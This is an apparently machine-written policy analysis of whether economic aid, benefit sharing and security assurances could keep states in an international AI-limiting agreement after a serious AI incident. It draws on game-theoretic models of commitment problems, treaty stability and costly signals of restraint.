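# Can Economic Aid and Security Guarantees Sustain International Cooperation on AI After a Serious Incident?

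## The question and the terms needed to answer it

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the agreements by which governments share AI, limit it, or check how others use it. According to Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, most efforts so far ask for transparency, classify risks or rely on voluntary restraint. Few constrain the development of the most capable systems. Chatham House argues that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis, because a crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens the governments and interests that would otherwise block them. An agreement that governments sign in alarm still has to last after the alarm passes. Economic aid for member states and guarantees of their security might help it last.

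### A hypothetical agreement

Suppose banks and electricity companies in several countries rely on the same AI system, and it begins to give faulty instructions. Power cuts follow, card payments stop, and hospitals run on generators for four days. Within eight months, sixty governments sign an agreement. Each member limits how large an AI system its companies may train without outside review and lets inspectors into its biggest data centres. The richer members promise the poorer ones computing capacity and a share of revenue.

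Three years later one member, a middle-sized state with a growing AI industry, considers leaving. Half of the promised capacity has arrived. The state's intelligence service suspects a neighbour of training a large system in secret. Voters' memories of the blackout have faded, and a domestic company claims it could lead the world within a year if the limits were lifted.

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models cooperation as two linked phases, reaching an agreement and sustaining it. In the first, states bargain over which of many possible treaties to adopt. All of them may prefer any of several treaties to none but rank those treaties differently, so each has a reason to hold out for its favourite. In the second, they face a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains in the short run by cheating but all lose if everyone cheats. Fear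 of retaliation can deter cheating if states care enough about the future. For instance, a state leaves its rival's spy satellites alone because it wants to keep its own.

Fearon also finds, less expectedly, that a long future makes states bargain harder at the start, because they will have to live with the terms for longer. A long future can therefore help an agreement survive but delay its signing. A crisis plausibly shortens the bargaining but leaves the enforcement problem unchanged, and it may leave some members with terms they come to resent.

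Climate economists Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler (2021), in *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, take from earlier work the point that a state needs a reason to ratify a demanding treaty, a reason to remain in it and a reason to comply with it. A state can remain in a treaty without complying, though the usual vocabulary obscures this. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, point out that economists call a treaty "self-enforcing" when its membership is stable, whether or not its members do what they promised. States also leave treaties openly. *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* gives the example of Canada, which in 2013 withdrew unilaterally from several environmental agreements, including the UN Convention to Combat Desertification.

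### Definitions

A *serious incident* is an event in which AI causes or enables harm, or nearly does so, on a scale that governments treat as a matter of national security. One example is a Chatham House scenario in which cascading AI failures freeze financial markets. The definition depends partly on how governments react, so the same damage might count as a serious incident one year and an industrial accident another.

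An *inclusive order* is a set of rules and institutions open to rivals and weaker states as well as to the leading powers and their allies. The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a modest example. Pax Silica, by contrast, is a selective, US-led grouping that Chatham House describes as a coalition around supply-chain security and economic advantage.

An *economic assurance* is a promise of money, technology or market access to states that join an agreement and comply with it. In the climate scheme of Gersbach and colleagues, for example, members pay an initial fee into a fund, and every year the fund pays part of its assets back to them in proportion to the emissions they have cut. A member that leaves loses all claims on later refunds. In the hypothetical AI agreement, the yearly allotment of computing capacity would serve the same purpose as these refunds.

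*Security Assurances* (Knopf, 2010) defines two kinds of security assurance. A *negative* assurance is a state's promise not to threaten or attack the recipient, and a *positive* assurance is a promise to help the recipient if someone else threatens or attacks it. Most examples concern nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers gave the first legally binding negative assurances under a protocol to the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America and the Caribbean a nuclear-weapon-free zone (NTI, *Proposed Internationally Legally-Binding Negative Security Assurances (NSAs)*). UN Security Council Resolution 255, an example of the positive kind, welcomed the intention of certain states to assist any non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that suffered nuclear aggression or the threat of it.

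Knopf expects friends of the United States with nuclear rivals nearby to value positive assurances most, and non-aligned states in less tense regions to prefer negative ones. The two kinds of assurance can conflict, because a state that promises nuclear protection to its friends must keep weapons ready, which makes its promise of restraint toward other states less convincing.

A *security guarantee* is a binding commitment to defend a state, such as the pledge by NATO's members to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Knopf counts alliance pledges as one type of positive assurance. This report uses a separate term for them because a treaty that obliges an ally to act gives a threatened state much stronger grounds for confidence than a resolution that welcomes another state's intention to help.

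Three technical terms recur. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change as developers release better ones. *Compute* is the processing power, mostly in specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. States can promise it as aid or limit it by treaty. *Verification* is how parties check that others are keeping to an agreement, through measures such as inspections of data centres or records of who holds which chips. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept verification provisions that would give third parties access to its training processes or to confidential model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a system behaves.

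### The commitment problem

A promise of aid or protection helps only if the recipient believes it. A *commitment problem* exists when the promiser may later gain by breaking its word and nobody can force it to keep it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) showed that such a problem can prevent a bargain that both sides want, even when neither misunderstands the other.

An example with invented numbers shows how his model works. Two states dispute something worth 1 a year to whoever holds all of it, and both value next year's benefits at nine-tenths of this year's. Holding all of it for ever is therefore worth 10, and an even split for ever is worth 5 to each state. If they fight, the winner takes everything for good. One state is about to decline, but today it has an even chance of winning. War would reduce its payoff by 2, so fighting is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to it, and it strongly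 prefers the split.

Next year, however, its rival's chance of victory will rise to 70 per cent. From then on, a war would be worth only 3 − 2 = 1 to the declining state, so the rival can demand nine-tenths of the prize every year, because the remaining tenth is also worth 1. Even if the rival hands over the whole prize this year to avoid war, the declining state gets only 1 now and, after discounting, 0.9 from the future, or 1.9 in all. That is less than the 3 it expects from attacking now, so it attacks. The rival would gladly promise to keep to the even split, but both states know that it will have no reason to do so once it is stronger.

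The rise from 50 to 70 per cent is a *power shift*, a change in relative strength large enough to alter which promises a state has reason to keep. Patell and Guest (2026) apply the idea to AI in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asking how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead that would let one state impose its will on all others and keep that position. They doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but they worry that other governments might fear it enough to act first. Power shifts also affect economic promises. Patell and Guest observe that if AI brings very fast growth, sums that look large today may look trivial later, so a deposit or fine that binds a government now could fail to bind it in ten years.

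### The participation condition

The choice before the hypothetical member fits into one line. A state stays in the agreement if

S + qA ≥ D − P

This *participation condition* is a deliberate simplification, made to compare arguments, and comes from no published model. Its symbols have the following meanings.

- S is the value of staying without an assurance. It includes protection from another incident and a say over the rules, less the cost of the limits and the danger of keeping them while a rival cheats.
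- A is the value of the assurance if it arrives in full.
- q is the probability, in the state's own estimate, that the promisers will deliver it. It runs from 0 to 1.
- D is the value of leaving, before any penalty. It includes freedom to train any system, and also whatever the state goes on enjoying from the restraint of those who remain.
- P is the expected penalty, meaning the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that others impose it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer relied in part on such a term. *Earth stewardship* attributes some of its success to the threat of trade restrictions against states outside it.

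The condition draws on an established idea that treaty economists call internal stability, which *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains as the absence of any incentive to leave. Economists need this idea because no third party can enforce such treaties, as Barrett (1994) stressed in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. Barrett also found that self-enforcing agreements attract few members where full cooperation would bring large gains, as Finus, Furini and Rohrer summarise in *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*. A state that leaves may still profit from the others' restraint, so D can grow along with S. How far this applies to AI depends on what restraint produces. Everyone benefits from a safer world, but a state whose rivals hold back may also gain a lead over them.

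A numerical example makes the disagreement about remedies easier to see. Suppose the wavering member puts S at 40, A at 20, q at one half, D at 60 and P at 5, in arbitrary units. Staying is worth 50 and leaving is worth 55, so it leaves. Just after the blackout, the same government might have put D at 45, because nobody wanted to face the next failure alone, and it would have signed without any assurance.

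People who trust in shared economic benefits would raise A. Increasing the assurance from 20 to 30 raises the value of staying to 55, which is just enough. Delivering the current assurance of 20 more reliably, with q at three-quarters, has the same effect. The refunding model of Gersbach and colleagues gives this approach some formal support. In their numerical illustration, a fund of less than 0.5 per cent of world output keeps every region in a climate treaty with modest targets. But no member in their model fears attack by another.

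Those who put security first start from that fear, because extra compute would be poor compensation for a state that expected to lose its independence. They would attribute the low S of 40 to the neighbour's suspected secret training. If a believable promise of restraint or protection reduced the danger enough to raise S to 45, the member would stay with its aid unchanged. A security assurance could also be counted in A, as long as it isn't counted twice, but it fits more naturally in S because fear of attack or domination changes the value of membership itself.

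Advocates of verification and penalties try to reduce the value of leaving instead. Inspections and chip controls would make it harder to race for the lead, lowering D to, say, 57, and a firmer threat of sanctions would raise P to 8. Leaving would then be worth 49 and staying 50, so the member would stay.

The remedies are unlikely to be interchangeable in practice, even though the arithmetic makes them look so. A power shift can lower q and raise D at the same time. Secret cheating is even harder to deter with aid, because a state that cheats undetected keeps receiving it, so qA appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. An economic assurance restrains hidden violations only to the extent that someone can detect them and stop the payments, so its effect on them depends on verification. Timing may also matter. In the climate model in *Reward and punishment in climate change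 dilemmas*, the best policy uses only rewards while few cooperate and switches to punishment once cooperation reaches a set level. If AI agreements worked the same way, aid would help more in forming an agreement than in sustaining it. The paper also acknowledges that states find it very difficult to punish one another under international agreements, so the better tool for the later stage may be unavailable when they need it.

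### What the condition leaves out

The inequality treats a state as one actor with one set of values, but governments change, and some sign treaties to bind their successors. *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) models policymakers who want future policy to be sustainable but are tempted to spend when they hold office themselves. More countries sign in this model than in the standard one, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. A treaty that attracts signatures because it binds later governments will probably face later governments that don't want to be bound.

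The analysis also leaves out firms. Chatham House notes that companies such as Google and OpenAI build the models, Nvidia and TSMC make the chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft run much of the cloud. A government that promises compute may therefore be promising something it does not own, which lowers q. Patell and Guest think the omission matters less for security fears. Governments can buy what companies make, and the US government has already given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million for military uses of AI. Rivals may also mistake a private company for an arm of the state. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo system reached superhuman skill at the board game Go, and Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's capabilities to American state power.

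Finally, every symbol stands for an estimate, and leaders can get these estimates wrong. A minister who believes a domestic company's boast that it will lead the world within a year will set D far too high. Fearon set such errors aside in 1995 to isolate what could divide even rational states. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change when new people take office, or when the same people get close to having overwhelming power, so an accurate judgment of the current government's intentions may be a poor guide to q.

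## The view that shared economic benefits keep states in an agreement

States that join an agreement to limit AI give up some economic growth. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines a treaty that would cap the computing power developers may use to train a system, and assumes that its signatories expect unrestricted AI to raise their growth rates substantially and for a long time. People who want to sustain such an agreement through shared benefits think that when a state accepts slower growth to make everyone safer, the others who benefit should compensate it. Without compensation, the state has a reason to leave once its fear of another incident fades.

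States without frontier AI have a further grievance, because other governments will probably write the rules. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) reports a United Nations finding about seven recent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only the members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, took part in all seven, and 118 countries took part in none. Many poorer countries also have weak digital infrastructure and little access to data. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations paper *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), they have few alternatives to foreign providers that largely fail to meet their needs. Limits on AI can look to their governments like a way of making this disadvantage permanent.

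The leading powers need states that are far behind in AI more than those states' present capabilities suggest, because they could catch up. Finke describes a state outside the treaty that starts far behind but buys enough chips to train a system at the treaty's limit, which puts it roughly level with the leading members. Offering such a state benefits to join early may be cheaper than responding after it has caught up.

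Some drafts acknowledge the need for compensation without providing any. Article VII of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a model treaty, would commit members to work in good faith towards measures for distributing AI's benefits globally, but it specifies no sum, payer or date. A government deciding whether to stay could hardly put a value on A, the full assurance, let alone on q, the probability of receiving it.

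### What donors could share

*Benefit sharing* means efforts to widen other countries' access to the economic and social gains from AI. Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, find several motives behind calls for it. Some advocates want faster growth in poor countries. Others want technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. Leading states may also use benefit sharing for geopolitical ends, to win support for their export rules, gain customers for their companies, or persuade other governments to adopt safety standards.

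Only the geopolitical motive for sharing benefits involves using them to hold an agreement together, and it conflicts with the wish for self-determination. A donor that wants compliance will prefer benefits it can withdraw, but recipients seeking independence will prefer ones they can keep. This conflict arises with all the options that Dennis and colleagues describe, which they group into development resources, access to advanced AI systems, and money.

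Development resources include compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. States could pool chips in a shared facility and grant access by agreed criteria, much as European states pool money for particle physics at CERN. Alternatively, governments, charities, international bodies or cloud companies could pay for developers in poorer countries to use cloud computing. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes controlled flows of compute, algorithms and data to developing countries, and cites the technology-transfer provisions in the World Trade Organization's intellectual property agreement as a precedent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes access to advanced chips as a key incentive, with imports allowed only for states that have a certified system for regulating frontier AI.

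If a member cheats, a provider can end its cloud access. Chips already in the country are much harder to retrieve, and nobody can take back an engineer's training. Resources may also be worth less to the recipient than they cost the donor. Compute is of limited use to a country without skilled staff, and about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access. Since A measures value to the member, a package that costs donors $4bn could count for much less.

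Access to finished AI systems spares recipients the expense of building their own, but the price is an obstacle. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Governments could subsidise access, or companies could charge less in poorer countries. A state can also lend foreign buyers the money, as the Export-Import Bank of the United States does, though it authorised only about $8 million for purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to groups that commercial developers neglect. Member states and development programmes would fund it jointly.

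How a member gets access to an AI model determines whether the developer can withdraw that access if the member breaks the rules. A developer that runs the model on its own machines can refuse the member's requests. If it publishes the model's weights instead, it permanently loses that power. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall such models after release, and that users can bypass their safeguards by training them further. A member can therefore rely on keeping a published model whether it stays in the agreement or leaves, so the model gives it no additional reason to stay.

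Money is the most flexible benefit, because recipients can spend it on AI or on anything else. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a sizeable fraction of world output. Governments could instead tax AI profits and enlarge their aid budgets, or contribute to a common fund. Under another proposal, the "AI Growth Bond", a public body would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. If a member cheats, donors can stop further payments but will rarely recover money already paid. The public body can suspend a member's dividends if it keeps the shares itself, but a member that owned its shares outright could keep them after leaving the agreement.

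### Tying benefits to restraint

Several proposals combine shared benefits with limits on AI. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, December 2025) has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety", so the non-proliferation pillar restricts what states may transfer under the other two.

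The detailed suggestions that followed show how hard it is to maintain all three pillars at once. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) collects ideas from an expert workshop, including patent pools like those that widened access to medicines and coalitions of countries with a common need, such as computing power or skills. It also proposes a shared public stock of datasets, models and software interfaces, modelled on India's digital payment system, and a commitment by governments to open-weight models. Small, efficient open-weight models probably pose little danger, but a state could often obtain them without joining an agreement, so they are a weak incentive to accept limits.

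O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes an agreement built around the exchange. The name recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which sought to promote civilian nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to common safety standards, share the benefits of safe systems, and use export controls to stop non-members from undercutting them by ignoring those standards. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation. O'Keefe thinks the United States and its allies could offer this bargain because they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain.

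The states that stood to gain most from frontier AI would have to pay. Recipients would help write the terms and could choose among subsidised models, help in adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe also warns that a member might accept chips and model weights, defect, and keep both. Benefits must therefore empower recipients without helping them escape the agreement. O'Keefe leaves open how to design such benefits.

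Some advocates of benefit sharing openly present it as a trade that serves the donor's own interest. They argue that a government will take risks to avoid losing an AI race if it expects the winner to take everything. A credible promise of a share in the winnings makes losing less harmful, so the government may do better by investing less in the race and accepting its share. Such a trade could bring states into a safety coalition, or persuade them to leave the most dangerous work to a leader that uses its lead to proceed carefully.

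Whether a benefit keeps a state in an agreement depends partly on whether it alters relative power. Cash or supervised use of a model mostly leaves the recipient's position relative to the donor unchanged, while a copy of a frontier model's weights, or a veto over the model's deployment, changes it considerably. A less powerful state might tighten its export rules in return for cash. A state with a large AI programme would probably want a share of power before giving up the programme, because otherwise the leading state could take the concession and later stop paying. Dennis and colleagues warn that, in some models of AI competition, sharing technology with a lagging state can improve its chances so much that it joins a race it would otherwise have avoided.

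### How much compensation is enough?

This example uses invented figures to illustrate what such a package would have to achieve. Suppose a member has an economy of $400bn. It expects unrestricted AI to add 2 per cent of output a year, or $8bn, and AI under the agreement to add 1.2 per cent, or $4.8bn, so membership costs it $3.2bn a year. For simplicity, assume that the safety it gains from membership exactly offsets its other reasons for leaving.

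Suppose donors offer a government a package worth $4bn a year to stay in the agreement, and leaving would be worth $3.2bn a year to it. The government will stay only if it thinks the chance of delivery is above 80 per cent. If it puts the chance at 85 per cent, the offer is worth $3.4bn to it and it stays. If it puts the chance at 70 per cent, the offer is worth $2.8bn and it leaves, even if the donors' intentions are the same in both cases.

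To keep a member that is only 70 per cent confident that they will pay, donors would have to promise about $4.6bn rather than $4bn. They could instead loosen the limits on AI. If the agreement let the member gain 1.3 per cent from AI, its loss would fall to $2.8bn and the original offer would be just enough. A small relaxation of the rules can thus replace a large improvement in trust, provided the rules remain useful for safety.

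If 2 and 1.2 per cent are instead additions to the yearly growth rate, as Finke's assumption about growth implies, the losses accumulate. If we ignore other growth, the member would be $3.2bn poorer in the first year than it would have been outside the agreement, $6.5bn poorer in the second, and about $37bn poorer in the tenth. A flat payment of $4bn would not cover the loss from the second year on, even if the member was certain to receive it. Compensation would have to grow with the AI economy, as dividends from AI companies might. An end date would also help, because donors may find ten years of rising payments easier to accept than an endless commitment. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits.

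Only benefits that the member would lack outside the agreement count towards the $4bn. Dennis and colleagues take seriously the possibility that benefit sharing is redundant because markets spread AI anyway. By early 2025, users in more than 150 countries had downloaded publicly available models hundreds of millions of times. If companies would have sold cheaply or given away a quarter of the package, it would be worth only $3bn, and no degree of trust could keep the member in the agreement.

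### Would the donors keep paying?

The record of ordinary aid gives recipients reason to doubt that promised aid will arrive. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income, but Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target in 2023. Existing sums for AI are also small. The United States pledged $100m through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, which would pay for nine days of the $4bn-a-year package for one member.

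Promises by companies are not obviously safer. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns, with any excess to go to a non-profit organisation, but by early 2025 reports said it planned to abandon that structure to attract investment. Access to technology can also change with an election. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described an American rule that sorted countries into three groups for buying advanced chips. President Trump's administration signalled that it would replace the rule before it was due to take effect. A government that had planned its data centres around the old terms would have had to start again. Dennis and colleagues observe that a state that has planned around an agreement's benefits becomes more vulnerable when they stop, so a broken promise can leave it worse off than no promise.

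Supporters have a good reply where giving also benefits the donor. Subsidised exports build markets for the donor's companies, and AI tools that defend one country's computer networks may stop an attack before it reaches another. A donor has less reason to withhold such benefits, so a recipient can sensibly assign them a higher q than it would assign to charity. Recipients with large markets can also retaliate. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, suggest that India, then OpenAI's second-largest market, might be able to demand better terms.

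But Wiaterek and Snoeij criticize how donors now conceive of benefit sharing. They expect sharing shaped by the rivalry between the United States and China to concentrate power further in those two countries. They also find a poor record in medical research, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material and usually failed to receive the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products.

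Dennis and colleagues describe how an offer of economic benefits could become coercive. A leading state might restrict a technology that would have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in exchange for concessions. Or it might supply a model until hospitals and ministries depend on it, then threaten to cut off access. Such dependence could well keep a state in an agreement by making it painful to leave, but it would not make membership worthwhile, and the government would have strong reason to look for another supplier.

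China might be that supplier. O'Keefe expects *Chips for Peace* to compete with Chinese offers of technological aid that carry fewer conditions. Such offers make leaving more attractive and force the coalition to provide more. Benefit sharing should therefore work much better if both leading powers belong to the agreement than if one of them offers rival benefits from outside.

### Dangerous transfers and growing demands

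Donors may need to be most cautious about giving the benefits that recipients want most, such as computing power and capable models. These can help a country improve its health service, but they can also help someone mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Wider access also makes oversight harder because more developers, under more governments, have to follow the same rules. A benefits package that makes another serious incident more likely would defeat the purpose of an agreement meant to prevent one.

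Careful design reduces this risk. Donors can let recipients use a model under supervision without handing over its weights, and cloud companies may be able to check whether customers are using shared compute to train dangerous systems. Controls built into chips might eventually limit how recipients can use them, although Dennis and colleagues think these controls need substantial further research. Each safeguard also reduces the recipient's independence. Cash avoids most of the problem, but a state could spend it on chips, so it still needs some monitoring if the recipient has AI ambitions of its own.

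Paying states to slow their AI programmes also gives other governments a reason to speed up theirs, so that they can demand more compensation. Existing members could threaten to leave unless they are paid more. Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing, so that members can react quickly if an outsider catches up. That period is short enough for a member to renew its threat at every annual budget.

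Suppose thirty states like the one in the example belong to the agreement, each receiving $4bn a year. If one obtains an extra $1bn by threatening to leave, and the others demand and get the same, donors pay an extra $30bn. A fixed formula, like the one in Gersbach and colleagues' climate fund, would make such bargaining harder, but donors would have to pay every member at the rate the most reluctant one requires. O'Keefe's menu of benefits would suit different countries better but give each of them more to negotiate over.

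Shared economic benefits would do little to keep the leading powers in an agreement. If restricting AI lowered the annual output of a $20tn economy by 0.8 per cent, compensation would come to $160bn a year, and there is no richer state to pay it. Finke assumes that the great powers in such a treaty would face only minor material penalties for breaking it and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Money would not settle their fear of each other, either. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a United States far ahead in AI might share some benefits with its competitors to reassure them about their basic economic and security interests, but they expect this to involve greater political and security difficulties than sharing with other recipients. The economic view is much more convincing for a middle-sized member worried about growth than for a rival that fears domination.

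### Paying for the package after an incident

The thirty members in the example would together cost donors $120bn a year. In normal times, donors with a combined output of $50tn could afford this, as it is about a quarter of one per cent of their income. If the incident had just cut their output by 2 per cent, however, they would have lost $1tn in a year, their tax revenues would have fallen, and they would be paying for repairs and relief at home. The package would still be small compared with the damage, but ministers would have to defend sending money abroad while their own voters were waiting for help. Dennis and colleagues identify pressure from domestic voters as an obstacle to aid even without a crisis. They do not discuss a donor in this position, and O'Keefe observes only that arms-control regimes have persistently lacked funds and that *Chips for Peace* would need a sizeable budget.

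Most of the suggested sources of money would shrink after a serious incident, when members would need more help. An incident that frightened customers and investors would reduce AI profits, and the agreement's limits might reduce them further, so a tax on those profits would raise less. The Windfall Clause would pay nothing until a company passed its very high threshold. A fund that held shares in AI companies would lose value along with them. Dennis and colleagues count it as an advantage that such a fund would grow as AI disrupted the economy, but that applies when the disruption comes from AI's success, not from a disastrous failure.

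Benefits in kind might be easier to finance. If the agreement caps training, some chips could become idle, and donors could offer them to members for running existing systems. Donor governments would still have to compensate the companies that own the chips. Export credit has a political advantage, because the money goes to the donor's own firms, but it leaves recipients with debts. A country may also not regard subsidised access to an AI system as compensation if a fault in a similar system has just forced its hospitals to run on generators for four days.

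States that join out of fear may need little or no payment at first. Their need for compensation grows as the fear fades and the growth they have forgone accumulates, by which time the donors' economies may have recovered. A sensible package might therefore start small and increase on a published schedule. This would save donors money in the first years, but members would have to rely on later governments to make the larger payments.

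Donors could protect q by setting money aside at the beginning, as the members of the climate fund do with their initial fees, but they would again need cash when they have the least. If any large economy escaped the damage, it could lend them the money. Donors could also fill a fund before any incident, but they would then be paying for an agreement that does not yet exist, when few of their voters would see the need for one.

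## The view that states must first be assured of their security

Suppose donors placed ten years of payments in a fund that later governments could not take back. A member that expected a rival to dominate it within those ten years might still leave the agreement, because the rival could then seize the fund or dictate how the member spent the money. People who put security first conclude that no aid package can keep a state in an agreement that seems to leave it defenceless.

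A power shift would also lower q, the recipient's estimate of the chance that aid will arrive. If a donor defaults, other members can close their markets or abandon the limits themselves, but a donor with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from either.

*Infinite Potential*, a report on a crisis exercise run by the American research organisation RAND, gives this view some support. Participants considered how American security would suffer if China reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, before any American company did. Their views on the value of an early lead influenced how seriously they considered responses that might help American AI but make a crisis more dangerous. However, the crisis was invented, and a real government might behave differently.

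### Rivals and weaker states

The leading power's rivals want it to promise restraint. China does not need an American pledge to defend it, but it might stay in an agreement if it believed that the United States would not use a lead in AI to overthrow its government. Weaker states also need protection, because a promise of restraint from Washington or Beijing would not stop a neighbour or a criminal group from attacking their power grids.

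Nuclear weapons widen the difference between these audiences. James Fearon, whose models of war and cooperation introduced the commitment problem, wrote a chapter for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AGI is unlikely to let any state safely conquer a country with well-protected nuclear forces. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden weapons at the same time. The operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and the attacker could never rehearse it. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon thinks even enormous AI-driven growth would not give a rival a good way to overthrow the North Korean government.

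Countries without nuclear weapons are more exposed. Fearon expects AGI to improve conventional forces, and he likens the first states to exploit it to Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that the technology will favour defenders once more than one state has it, but a poor country may not have it.

If Fearon is right, nuclear-armed rivals have the least reason to fear domination, but they may fear it anyway. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that peace depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. A mistaken belief could lead to a *preventive attack*, which a state launches to weaken a rival before it becomes more dangerous. Mueller also warns against assuming that China thinks this way. Its leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy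 the technology and make better use of it.

Mueller considers a strategy that combines reassurance with reward. A state could offer its rival transparency or shared technology to make peace more attractive than an attack. Economic benefits would then be part of a security policy, but only if there were also some reason to believe that the giver would not later use its strength against the recipient.

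### Why a stronger state's promises are hard to believe

Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could provide such a reason by showing restraint towards countries whose survival it could threaten. In their model, a leading state signals restraint, and its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Only the leader knows whether it is aggressive or restrained, meaning that it has nothing to gain from domination.

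Some invented numbers illustrate the model. Peace counts as zero for both sides. In a war now, each side would lose 20. Under domination, the rival would lose 400 and an aggressive leader would gain 100. The rival compares a certain loss of 20 with a possible loss of 400, so it fights if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20/400, or 5 per cent.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which Patell and Guest cite, explains how a power shift can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other's strength and aims. Fearon's declining state was in this position, and it attacked because its rising rival could not bind itself. AI creates an extreme version of this *power shift problem*, because a government's promise has to restrain it after it has become far stronger. Its good behaviour today is weak evidence of what it would do once nobody could resist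 it.

The *type shift problem* is that intentions may change. Suppose the rival is certain that the leader's present government is restrained, but two elections will be held before the leader gains its advantage. If each election has a 3 per cent chance of replacing a restrained government with an aggressive one, the combined chance is about 6 per cent. That exceeds the rival's limit of 5 per cent, so the rival fights even though it fully trusts the present government. Patell and Guest note that no official has ever held the power that domination would bring, so adversaries may assume the worst.

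A penalty larger than the gains from domination would keep even an aggressive successor from breaking the promise. But a penalty that is large enough today may be too small after AI has made domination more valuable.

### Five ways to promise restraint

Patell and Guest examine four kinds of costly signal, using a classification from the political scientist Kai Quek, and one more drastic step.

A state *ties its hands* by arranging to face a penalty if it later breaks its word. The United States could publicly vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. If it broke the vow, voters might punish the government and foreign governments might stop trusting it. In the example, a penalty of 60 would be too small, because an aggressive leader would still gain 100 − 60 = 40 from domination. A penalty above 100 would deter even an aggressive leader, so the rival would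 no longer need to know which kind of leader it faced.

Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation could hurt it so much. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain from it. Foreign governments usually punish one another in later dealings, which a dominant state could ignore. In one special case, however, the promise would also reveal intentions. If the penalty for breaking it was very large, an aggressive leader might prefer to fight at once, for fear that its rival would catch up while its advantage went unused. It would then refuse to make the promise, which would reveal that it was aggressive.

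*Sunk costs* are costs that a state pays immediately, whatever it does later, such as US spending on research into making AI systems obey a published rule against violating sovereignty. In the example, a restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid a war that would cost 20. An aggressive leader would pay up to 120, because avoiding war would also let it collect the 100 from domination. The rival learns nothing from the payment, since an aggressive leader would match any sum a restrained one would offer.

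*Installment costs* are costs that fall due later and that the state must pay whether or not it keeps its promise. Employing those researchers year after year would be one. But an aggressive leader would accept this cost too, because it would not make domination less profitable. Spending on this research might not even look like a sacrifice, because developers and governments already want AI systems that follow their instructions.

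*Reducible costs* are costs that a state bears up front and recovers if it behaves as promised. The United States could place AI chips in a foreign country that would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. In the example, the chips would have to be worth more than 100, the same threshold as for tied hands. But losing them would hurt the government even if voters did not mind the broken promise and no foreign government dared to complain. Patell and Guest therefore consider reducible costs among the more promising signals, although states have almost no experience using them to show restraint.

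A *foreclosure guarantee* is a step that makes breaking a promise very difficult or impossible, not merely disadvantageous. American developers might remove the abilities needed for domination from their AI systems, or train the systems to refuse any request to design a superweapon, even one from the US government. If rivals were sure this had worked, they would not need to trust anyone's intentions.

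They could hardly be sure, though. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. A rival would also have to confirm that no secret system existed, which might require tracking large amounts of compute across the United States. Even a system that never helped design weapons could contribute to civilian research with military uses.

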